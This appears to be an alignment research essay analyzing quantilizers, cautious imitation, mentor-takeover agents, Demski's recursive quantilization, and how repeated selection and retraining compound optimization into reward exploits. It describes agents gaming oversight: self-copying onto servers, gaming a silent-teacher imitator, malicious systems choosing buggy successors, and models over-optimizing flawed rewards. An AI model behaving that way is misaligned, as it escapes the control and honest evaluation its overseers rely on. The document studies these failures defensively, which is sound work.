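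None of this violates the quantilizer's cost bound. The base policy finishes a 65-brick tower about twice in 10^39 attempts, and after selection that strong, the bound doesn't rule anything out. A KL limit of 10 nats would let the agent finish the tower in at most about 12% of its runs, but it wouldn't make those runs safer. If the agent reached that rate with the least possible divergence, 60% of the finished towers would still involve a murder.

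The danger comes from actions that give the agent more options later. Kwa's realistic example is an agent that copies itself onto a thousand servers. He leaves out oversight, the agent's actual goals and the way training selects among plans, and describes the model as more interesting than directly worrying. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent always finishes the tower, since a real agent could fail or give up.

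### An imitator that asks for help

For the imitator's part of the problem, the proposed remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator takes seriously every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain:

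| | Action A | Action B | Action X | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second hypothesis | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, so with the remaining 20% probability, the imitator asks a person what to do. It learns only from actions that a person chose, so an agent can't teach it that silence is normal by staying silent.

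The cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, provided the true description of people is among the hypotheses it treats as plausible. Any agent's divergence from people is then at most its divergence from the cautious imitator, so a limit of 10 nats from the imitator is also a limit of 10 nats from people. The same holds for the maximum probability ratio, so the quantilizer's bound again holds relative to people. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

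The guarantee requires the true description to be on the list and α to be well below its prior weight w, because the chance that the true description ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w. Both requirements are doubtful for a real person, since no program on a practical list will describe a person exactly and nobody knows w.

It also has a price in requests. The theorem says that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

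(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

A finite total means that requests become rarer, although they may never stop. In the 2021 paper's toy example, the imitator learns to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It has 531,441 equally likely hypotheses and 17 possible actions, and α = 10^−14. The bound on the total is then about 2 × 10^50, which would permit a request at every step for longer than any agent will run. In simulation, the imitator made an average of 487 requests in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The bound is very loose, at least in an example this simple.

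Computation is the larger obstacle. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not repeat the teacher experiment with it. A designer could train several models and take the lowest probability among them, but the guarantee fails if all the models share a mistake about people. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this method where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important hypotheses.

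The cautious imitator doesn't remove Kwa's shortcut either. It keeps the agent close to what people really do, but if people would press the button once in 10^20 steps, pressing it is still the better choice in a long enough task. A finite limit rules out pressing the button only if people would never press it.

### Objections and later work

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if we can predict which results deserve a reward in a new situation, we can probably also predict what normal behaviour would be there. The first commenter's answer seems right for many tasks. It is easy to recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria, even when no ordinary person would have taken the steps that led there. The paper accepts much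 of this objection. The stated hope is for an agent that is moderately superhuman and not catastrophic, and the paper says that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour may limit what the agent can achieve.

A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested also penalizing divergence in a summary of the text. The summary "the teacher never speaks" would stand out more than any single empty line. But summarizing can never increase the KL divergence between two given policies, so the extra penalty would help only if it used a separate and better model of what summaries of human conversations look like.

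Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit and use the imitator's weakness. Their agent predicts the world in the same open-minded Bayesian way and maximizes expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include worlds where the reward falls to −L forever. After long experience of good rewards, such worlds have little weight. But when something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that this event triggers the fall, for the same reason that the imitator couldn't rule out silence after snow in July. If the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. At L = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of the permanent loss is enough to bring the mentor in.

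They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent never causes event E before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, partly because it learns from mentors by handing them control at random, less and less often. A mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas an overseer has to spot every dangerous one. But each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L required to cover it, which also doubles the theorem's limit on the number of safety takeovers. For a 30-bit event, L has to exceed a billion even before accounting for C.

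This agent isn't computable either, and approximating it brings back a familiar problem. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies an agent whose learned model of the world differs from the ideal Bayesian one by η bits of KL divergence on the training data. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

δ + √(0.35 × c × η),

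where δ is the chance that the policy enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training policy did. With η = 0.001 and c = 100, the second term is 0.19. For an agent whose returns can fall to −L, the possible error grows in proportion to L, so a large L makes the takeover rule much harder to approximate. The error can also concentrate in rare histories. In one that training reaches once in a million runs, it can be a million times the average. Suwandi derives a stricter threshold that never misses a takeover the ideal agent would make, at the cost of extra ones.

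Ebtekar and Cohen name two more limits. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it can't achieve something that no mentor could. It might also build a successor without the same constraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

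## Quantilizers that choose the goals and base policies of later quantilizers

Some designs deliberately use one quantilizer to select a system that supplies the score and base policy for the next. The simplest version keeps the same score throughout and uses each round's output as the next round's base policy. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.1. The first round leaves the best 100 plans, the second leaves the best ten, and the third leaves only the best one, so three mild selections are enough here to make a maximizer. In general, n rounds leave the top fraction q^n of the original base policy.

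The bound on risk also multiplies with each round, as it does in per-step selection. If the base policy produces a catastrophe with probability c, the bound after n rounds is c/q^n. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and so guarantees nothing.

This also holds if the score changes between rounds, because each round can make any plan up to ten times as likely. But the actual risk only rises that fast if catastrophic plans score in the top tenth every round. If the scores are unrelated to whether a plan is catastrophic, the risk stays at one in a million, and if catastrophic plans tend to score lower, it falls.

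Selecting less in each round restores the bound here too. But if the score stays the same, the extra rounds add nothing, because ten rounds that each keep the best 79% are identical to a single 0.1-quantilizer. Extra rounds help only if the later scores or base policies are better than the first ones.

### Recursive quantilization

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a scheme in 2018, called recursive quantilization. A quantilizer needs a base policy that people trust, but they may not know how to write one down. A machine could learn one from human feedback, but learning is a search through hypotheses, and searching hard for whatever fits the feedback can exploit the feedback's mistakes. Demski therefore uses a quantilizer for the search. That quantilizer needs its own base policy, which another quantilizer has to find, and so on.

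His 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, contains the first formal version. Each object the quantilizer selects has four parts: an output for the user, a score, a base policy and a value of q. Each round draws three objects independently and takes the score from one, the base policy from another and q from the third. The quantilizer then uses these three parts to select a new object. The process stops when another round would leave the distribution of objects unchanged.

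Many distributions have this property, including harmful ones, and the starting point determines which one the process reaches. *Learning Normativity* describes how malicious objects in the first generation could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. The malicious objects would then be gone from the final distribution, so feedback against them there would have no effect.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski posted the following month, selects question-answering systems instead. Users can ask such a system ordinary questions, but they can also ask it how to score other question-answering systems and which distribution of them is safe to choose from. The scheme works as follows:

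1. People supply a base policy over systems and a score based on their feedback. A quantilizer selects from that base policy.
2. A learned model is trained to imitate the quantilizer's output, which makes sampling faster. This is distillation.
3. Two systems are drawn independently from the learned model. One supplies a new score and the other a new base policy.
4. A quantilizer uses both, distillation follows, and the process returns to step 3.

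As part of the human feedback, people inspect the code and reasoning of example systems and label each system good or bad, so that later systems learn to inspect one another, though no system evaluates itself. This approach resembles iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for improving a model in rounds, except that in his scheme a person makes the decisions at every stage. Demski wants the systems to be able to improve how decisions are made, which could make them more capable but also leaves more room for error.

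One commenter worried that the first few pieces of feedback could lock in a bad way of interpreting later feedback. The reply proposed restarting the whole process whenever new feedback arrives, so that the first round is always evaluated with the original human score, using all the feedback. Doing this every time would take too many resources, and the reply presents it as an ideal to approximate.

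### Demski's objections to his own scheme

Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point. His first objection is that risk multiplies with each round, and the scheme keeps quantilizing until nothing changes, by which time the bound may no longer limit the risk. Distillation can make this worse. If the learned model makes some systems twice as likely as the quantilizer did, each round can raise the risk by a factor of 20, and the bound stops limiting the risk after five rounds instead of six.

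The factors multiply only if each base policy resembles the previous round's output. They would not multiply if every system kept proposing the original human base policy, but Demski's next objection would still apply. If a round happens to draw a system with a poor score or base policy, it may select a bad system, which then supplies poor inputs to later rounds, and nothing in the scheme automatically corrects this.

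The quantilizer's bound provides some protection, because it holds however bad the score is. Call a system sound if at most one in a million systems in the base policy it proposes is unsound. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer using that base policy selects an unsound system with probability at most one in 100,000, even under the worst possible score. Leaving distillation errors aside, a round can go wrong only if it starts from an unsound base policy or selects an unsound system from a sound one. The total risk therefore grows by at most one in 100,000 per round and takes at least 100,000 rounds to reach 1.

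The difficulty is that "unsound" has to include every system that would choose bad goals or base policies for its successors. A mediocre action is harmless in an ordinary quantilizer, but a mediocre system here may choose the goals of every system after it, and mediocre systems are common. If 5% of the systems in the base policy are unsound and a bad score ranks them all in the top 10%, a 0.1-quantilizer would select one half the time.

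Demski hopes for a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which the process corrects its own mistakes. For this to work, even a flawed base policy must contain enough good systems, and the score must be good enough for the quantilizer to find them. Suppose an unsound base policy leads to an unsound selection only half the time, and a sound one does so one time in 100,000, as before. The risk of an unsound selection in each round then levels off at one in 50,000. But the starting distribution must already put the process inside the basin with very high probability.

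Demski also doubts that q can be large enough. Few systems will fit the human feedback closely enough to be useful, and many others could have coherent values of their own and lead to quite different results. Suppose that one system in a billion is what people want, while 1,000 in a billion have other values and would be catastrophic. The catastrophic fraction c is then one in a million, and finding the good system requires q to be about one in a billion, so c/q is 1,000.

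The guarantee is therefore empty, but the quantilizer would not necessarily select a catastrophic system. A good score would rank most of the 1,000 below the one that fits the feedback. But the scheme would then rely on the score to prevent catastrophe, and a quantilizer is meant to be safe even when the score is wrong.

### When the risks have a small sum

Demski's possible answer to the multiplying bound is that quantilizers in later rounds may be better at recognizing catastrophes. They could then select against dangers that earlier quantilizers could only limit by optimizing less. The risks would still add up, but if they shrink fast enough from round to round, the total could stay negligible forever.

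For example, suppose the first round has a risk of 10 in a million and each later round has half the risk of the one before. The total, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, stays below 20 in a million no matter how many rounds there are. The table compares this with two series whose totals grow without limit. In one, the risk of round n is 10/n in a million. In the other, the risk halves each round until it reaches one in a million, where it stays because the systems share a blind spot.

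| Rounds | Total risk if it halves every time | Total risk if it falls as 1/n | Total risk if it halves down to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 in a million | 29 in a million | 25 in a million |
| 1,000 | 20 in a million | 75 in a million | about 1,000 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 in a million | 144 in a million | no guarantee |

The 1/n series grows without limit, but so slowly that this hardly matters in practice. The floor is a more serious problem, and it is plausible because each generation learns to judge systems from the one before and may inherit its blind spots.

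Halving the risk each round is also hard because selection raises it tenfold. The systems selected in the first round have a risk of up to one in 100,000. For the second round's risk to be one in 200,000, its base policy must have a risk of one in two million, so the selected systems have to propose a base policy 20 times safer than they are. Later generations have to do the same, even though the easiest dangers to detect will probably be gone after a few rounds. Demski says it isn't clear how to argue that the improvement would be large enough.

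A designer can make the permitted chance of one kind of error shrink with each decision. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adopts an update only after a statistical test shows an improvement. If the permitted chance of a wrong acceptance on test k is δ/[k(k+1)], the chances add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. With δ = 0.05, the first three are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. In a short trial with an image classifier, the system accepted an update that raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the next one, which had scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain on a fresh sample.

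The smaller error rates require moderately more evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 240,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a one-point improvement a 90% chance of passing the first test, and about 630,000 are enough for the thousandth. If the evidence per test cannot grow, progress may eventually stop. For example, if no test result is ever more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless update, the expected number of acceptances over all time is at most 1,000 × 0.05, or 50.

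This guarantee requires a fixed measure of success and an evaluator that updates cannot change. It doesn't carry over to recursive quantilization, because Demski's scheme replaces the evaluator every round. The guarantee also concerns average performance, so an update could pass the test and still cause a rare catastrophe.

Screening for danger itself can be much more restrictive. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a classifier that accepts or rejects proposed changes using measurements whose values overlap for safe and unsafe changes. If the permitted rate of accepting unsafe changes falls as n^−p, with p above 1, the classifier accepts a finite expected number of safe changes, even over unlimited time. This result may not hold for some slower schedules that also have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n).

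Suppose a classifier judges changes by a normally distributed measurement whose mean differs by one standard deviation between safe and unsafe changes. If it accepts one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most 87 in a million safe ones. If it may accept only one in a billion unsafe changes, it can accept at most about three in ten million safe ones.

The theorem assumes that the classifier doesn't keep getting better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones, but Demski hopes that it will. For the classifier to accept half of the safe changes, the gap between its average scores for safe and unsafe changes would have to be 4.75 standard deviations at a false-acceptance rate of one in a million, and 6 at one in a billion. A proof that the risks add up to a small total would need to show that successive generations keep widening this gap for dangers that people cannot check for them.

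### Small changes to a trusted system

A comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests a less ambitious use of quantilizers, in which each round would sample only small modifications of the current system. This addresses the objection about q, because catastrophic changes would only have to be rare among small modifications of a good system, and good systems would no longer have to be common among all possible systems.

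The comment also proposes that every new system should have to beat all its predecessors, perhaps on several measures at once, and that the process should stop when this isn't possible. One of the measures would be the chance of catastrophe, which might have to halve with each new system. But the earlier systems would estimate that chance, so a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

Requiring measured improvement doesn't guarantee real improvement either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which the measured score rises every round while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks but exceeds the test's time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its measured score is 5, but it can solve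 only five tasks. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The example shows that this decline can happen without deception, but not how often it would.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small modification. A tiny change to a neural network's weights might reverse its goals, so the comment suggests comparing the systems' answers instead. But changing a single answer can make the system prefer successors with different goals. The comparison would then also have to cover the answers of its successors and of their successors, which makes suitable modifications increasingly hard to sample.

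Scrivens makes the idea precise for cases where distance in the weights predicts behaviour well. If a tested system has a safety margin m, and a change of size x to its weights can alter the relevant behaviour by at most L × x, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, all 50 sampled changes within this distance were safe. However, L was estimated, and "safe" only meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its initial value. The test therefore gives little evidence about which goals a system would choose for its successors.

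The guarantee can last for any number of rounds if the distance is always measured from the original tested system, but then the accepted changes together can never take the system further than m/L from where it started. Measuring from the latest system removes this limit but allows the same gradual drift that limits on single training updates do. Another commenter compares this drift to evolution, in which organisms change little within a generation but lineages can end up almost anywhere. Each new system would therefore need its own safety test before it could serve as the next starting point.

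## Repeated rounds of selection and retraining

In Demski's scheme, each system chooses its successor's goal. A simpler loop, in which the scoring method usually stays the same, is already common in language-model training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or checker scores them, and the developers train the model on the best ones. They then repeat the process with the new model.

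Repeated selection and retraining saves a lot of sampling, because a model that has learned from its better attempts finds rare answers more often. But each round usually limits only how far the model can move from the previous round's model, so the limit on one round is a poor guide to how far the model can move over the whole process.

### How cautious rounds add up

Call the original model P₀, and suppose each round maximizes average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the previous round's model. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/b) and rescales. The first two rounds therefore give

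P₁(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^(U(y)/b),

P₂(y) ∝ P₁(y) × e^(U(y)/b) = P₀(y) × e^(2U(y)/b).

After k rounds the exponent is kU(y)/b, the same as after one round from the original model with a coefficient of b/k. Ten cautious rounds at b = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at b = 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one round at b = 1 can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely, and ten rounds can make it at most 22,000 times as likely.

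*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states this identity as a theorem. If the reward changes between rounds, the rewards from all rounds add up, as *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) shows.

Suppose that a model gives ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good answers 10% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The reward model gives ordinary answers 0.5 and good ones 0.8, but it mistakes the exploit for a perfect answer and gives it 1. With b = 1, the loop produces the following:

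| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.005 nats |
| 5 | 66.1% | 33.0% | 0.9% | 0.21 nats |
| 10 | 29.4% | 65.7% | 4.9% | 1.1 nats |
| 20 | 1.4% | 63.8% | 34.8% | 3.2 nats |
| 40 | almost 0% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 6.6 nats |

The share of good answers peaks at 77% in round 14 and then falls, which is over-optimization. Each round moves the model at most about 0.012 nats from the previous round's model, and all forty steps add up to 0.23 nats. A developer who estimated the model's divergence from the original by adding up these steps would underestimate it by a factor of almost thirty.

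*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that after k exact rounds the average reward is within

b × ln(1/p₀) / k

of the highest possible, where p₀ is the original model's chance of a top-scoring answer. The loop therefore approaches a maximizer over the answers that the original model could give. Rarity offers little protection, because p₀ enters only through its logarithm. By this bound, a one-in-a-billion exploit needs only three times as many rounds as a one-in-a-thousand exploit. Real rounds usually stop before they reach their best policy, so they move the model less than the identity implies.

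### The cross-entropy method

The oldest example of this loop is the cross-entropy method, which people used for simulation and optimization long before language models. According to *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020), its original purpose was to estimate the probability that a score exceeds a high threshold. The method draws samples from a distribution, keeps an "elite" group with the highest scores, refits the distribution to that group and repeats. Each round is mild, but together the rounds optimize the score. As the threshold approaches the best possible score, the fitted distribution puts most of its probability near the best solution, according to *Robust Routing and Cross-Entropy Estimation*.

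Refitting can make repeated selection a stronger optimizer than exact selection. Suppose we generate many sequences of 100 fair coin tosses, and each round keeps the 10% of sequences with the most heads. The method then sets each coin's chance of heads to its share of heads in the kept sequences and tosses all the coins independently again. Exact selection would leave the top 10^−n of the original sequences after n rounds.

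| Rounds | Average heads with refitting | Average heads with exact selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 67 | 63 |
| 4 | 83 | 70 |
| 8 | 100 | 78 |

After eight rounds of exact selection, every sequence is at most 10^8 times as likely as under fair coins. With refitting, the coins always land heads, so the all-heads sequence is about 10^30 times as likely as under fair coins. The refitted distribution preserves how often each coin lands heads, but not the tendency in the kept sequences for tails on some coins to come with extra heads on others. The new sequences therefore vary almost as widely as the old ones, and the next round again has much better ones to choose from. In effect, refitting turns whole-trajectory selection into per-step selection. A language model can represent such relationships between the parts of an answer, but it may also learn the features of selected answers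 separately and combine them in new ways.

The method can also select for luck instead of quality. In an example from *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on the method's convergence problems, one decision always scores 1, while a second scores 2 or −2 with equal chance and so averages 0. Of 100 samples split evenly between the two decisions, about 25 score 2, all from the second. The best ten samples therefore all come from the second decision, and after one round the method always chooses it, despite its lower average. Random errors in a reward model can cause the same problem in a training loop.

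### Distilling best-of-N repeatedly

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) distils best-of-n sampling into a model, then repeats the process from the new model. The best of n draws from the original model falls below that model's percentile u with probability u^n, so the best of n draws from the new model does so with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After M rounds, the result is equivalent to best-of-n^M from the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024, and twenty rounds to best-of-1,048,576.

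The practical version always uses best-of-2. It selects relative to an anchor, which is a slowly moving average of the model's weights. At every training step, the anchor shifts a small fraction of the way towards the current model. On a summarization task, the reward from one-off distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 soon levelled off, while the reward from the repeated version kept rising. Both approaches achieved about the same reward at a given divergence from the original model, so the repeated version gained more reward by moving further from that model.

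With Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, divergence from the original model rose linearly during training. The theory predicts a steady rise, since each exact round of best-of-2 produces a model only 0.19 nats from its predecessor but eventually adds 0.69 nats of divergence from the original. At a given divergence, the method achieved more reward than standard reinforcement learning with any of four KL penalties. At the same reward, updating the anchor gradually also kept divergence lower than replacing it every 50 steps.

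Sessa and colleagues see it as an advantage that developers don't have to choose N or a penalty strength in advance. But the method therefore doesn't limit the total amount of optimization, and they acknowledge that too large an N eventually causes over-optimization. Developers can add a penalty for diverging from the anchor, but because the anchor moves, the penalty slows the drift without capping it. The developers of Gemma 1.1 trained their models with this method and got competitive results, which shows that the loop is useful if developers stop it before it over-optimizes.

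### Training on what people choose

The same loop can arise without anyone planning it. An image generator offers four pictures, a user publishes the best one, and that picture ends up in the next model's training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model the user as picking one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^reward. One round makes any output at most K times as likely. For very large K, a round is a KL-regularized step with b = 1, so t rounds are equivalent to one round with b = 1/t.

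For any K of at least 2 and a reward with an upper limit, the average reward provably converges to the highest level the original model could reach, and the variation in reward disappears. If the original model has a nonzero chance q of producing a top-scoring output, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. This is a q-quantilizer whose q is set by the original model rather than chosen by a designer. If only one output in a billion earns the top reward, the upper bound on the final expected hidden cost is a billion times the original model's expected hidden cost.

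Ferbach and colleagues tested this on small images from ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up generating almost only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward did not specify a class, it had an unintended side effect that compounded over the rounds: the classes became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some than others.

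### Resetting the reference during long training

Developers sometimes move the reference policy on purpose. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which they used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a small KL penalty because it stabilized training and preserved variety in the answers. But as the model moved away from its reference, the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer.

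The first reset provides the clearest evidence. Extending the first run sharply lowered scores on programming problems, but when the researchers reset and continued with the same settings, scores improved further. The reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so this comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Later in the eight-run sequence, the researchers also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples per prompt.

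Over the whole process, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model did not follow even on easy problems.

The identity implies that resetting the reference m times can divide the effective coefficient by m + 1. In this experiment, there was little protection even before the first reset. The coefficient was 0.0001, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the best policy could make an answer e^10,000 times as likely. The experiment shows that resets can prolong useful training, but it doesn't show whether they are safe with a flawed reward.

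*TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that when models are repeatedly trained directly on preferences, a model that has learned from wrong labels becomes the reference for the next round, and later rounds can amplify the error. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that careless choices of samples and references can make such training oscillate or reduce the variety of the model's outputs, but also identifies settings that avoid both problems.

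### New feedback can reverse the trend

These results assume that the flaws in the score persist. Developers who train on human feedback often collect new comparisons between rounds, which lets people judge the outputs that the previous reward model scored too highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests how much this helps.

In each of four iterations, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared them in place of people. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons, then optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

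In the first iteration, the true score, given by the large model, became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, models that restarted from the original each time still had positive scores at that distance. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training it on only the newest 1,000, the same number as in the first iteration, also prevented the collapse, so the improvement cannot be due only to having more data. Most of the gains came in the first three iterations, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

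The starting point of each iteration mattered too. Models that continued from the previous iteration carried over its divergence. They over-optimized again in the second iteration, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with new reward models. With the same method of combining data, models that restarted from the original improved in every iteration. Models that started each iteration partway between the previous starting point and the trained model improved steadily on average, but they did not catch up with the restarted models, and the seeds that had over-optimized most did not recover.

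New feedback can therefore correct the reward without repairing the model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, because the new reward cannot reinforce better answers if the model no longer produces them. The result is strong evidence that repeated training need not get worse every round, but it comes from small models and simulated preferences, and it concerns average quality. Repeated rounds of feedback would not remove a flaw that the human judges share.

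### Self-training over many rounds

Loops without outside feedback look worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy in all six rose, levelled off and then declined. In the one they examined most closely, the model invents mathematics problems, answers each several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. They measured its progress on 500 separate problems with known answers:

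| Round | Answers correct | Problems with a correct answer in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The model concentrated on fewer solutions and lost the ability to solve some problems at all. Training rewards answers that match the model's own majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

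To stop the loop in time, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on each round's problems and answers, then measure how hard the next round's text is for it to predict. If the new text is hardly any harder than the old, the loop is producing little new material to learn from. Stopping after two such rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the best checkpoint in hindsight. In a separate test with their own training method, adding outside problems after the stop raised the average mathematics score by 2.1 points.

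*Better, Faster* (2026) found a similar rise and fall over five rounds when two common methods were used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A third method, which collected more of the difficult examples, kept improving, though by less each round. This suggests some of the decline comes from overtraining on easy problems.

An exact checker doesn't always prevent a decline either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on programming problems and used a program to grade the answers. In a single 200-step run, a 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 25% of the problems to 81% by step 50, then fell almost to zero. Lin calls this over-optimization, but it differs from exploiting a flawed score because the model also failed on the measure it was training on. The run is therefore better evidence of unstable training than of harm that the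 score missed.

KL penalties did not help in this experiment. After three successive 50-step runs, the model trained without a penalty solved 22% of the problems, compared with 8% with a fixed penalty coefficient and 0% with a rising one. Lin attributes this to each run using the previous run's damaged final model as its reference, so that the penalty kept the new model close to the damaged one. The result is therefore evidence against changing the reference between runs, but not against keeping the same reference throughout.

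After ten successive runs of up to 20 steps each, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of the problems. Stopping each run shortly after its expected peak and continuing from its best checkpoint raised this to 22.2%. Training with GRPO without early stopping gave 20.7%. Combining the two gave 17.0%, because one of three chains collapsed in its last run. In an earlier test of three successive runs in Python, always continuing from the best checkpoint ended at 0.4%, compared with 24.2% for carrying on without going back. Returning to a good checkpoint can help a lot, but these results don't show that it is a reliable safeguard.

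### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to stop the coefficient from shrinking is to measure every round's divergence from the original model. A developer can also keep the moving reference, which makes each update smoother, and add the original as a fixed anchor. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives an update of this kind, which for a fixed reward is

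P_(t+1)(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(αη) × P_t(y)^(1−αη) × e^(ηU(y)),

where η is the step size and α the strength of the anchor. Each round now undoes a fraction αη of the change so far. Starting from P₀, after t rounds the exponent on the original model is

U(y) × (1 − (1 − αη)^t) / α.

This approaches U(y)/α, so an unlimited number of rounds never goes beyond a single round with coefficient α. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, ten rounds cover 65% of the distance to that limit and forty cover 98.5%. The developer has to keep a copy of the original model in memory and accept that improvement eventually stops, which led Liu and colleagues to reset their reference.

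Mixing original data into every round can give a stricter guarantee. Let s be the share of selected outputs in the training data, with original data making up the rest. If R_t is the largest probability ratio after round t, the next round satisfies

R_(t+1) ≤ (1 − s) + s × K × R_t.

As long as s is below 1/K, the ratio therefore never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK), however many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues state their result as a limit on KL divergence, but they prove this stronger bound along the way. When users choose among four images and 20% of the data is selected, no output becomes more than four times as likely as under the original distribution. The quantilizer's cost bound then holds for the whole process.

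The resulting selection is very weak. A single 0.25-quantilizer has the same cap of four and always returns an answer from the top quarter, while the mixed model would do so at most 40% of the time. Ferbach and colleagues' own test used a larger share of selected data, one third of the total. The theorem covers that share only when people choose between two outputs. The image classes nevertheless stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose before levelling off.

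*Faster WIND* (2024) gives a related result for repeated best-of-N. With suitable mixing, the loop converges to the solution of a game that penalizes divergence from the reference, but without mixing, it solves the game without that penalty.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when an adversary manipulated the selection. People's preferences may shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) proposes choosing both the reference data and its share to steer where the model and the preferences settle.

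The table applies the remedies to the earlier example to make their drawbacks easier to compare. The first five rows show a loop that runs for a long time with the flawed reward. In the last two rows, people notice the exploit after round ten, and a new reward model gives the exploit a reward of 0.

| Remedy | Good answers | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None, after 40 rounds | 3% | 97% |
| Every round measured from the original, coefficient 1 | 13% | 0.2% |
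| Moving reference with a fixed anchor, α = 0.1 | 66% | 4.9% |
| Half original data in every round | 14% | 0.2% |
| One-tenth original data in every round | 6% | 72% |
| New reward, ten more rounds from the current model | 98% | 0.002% |
| New reward, restart from the original, coefficient 0.1 | 69% | 0.0002% |

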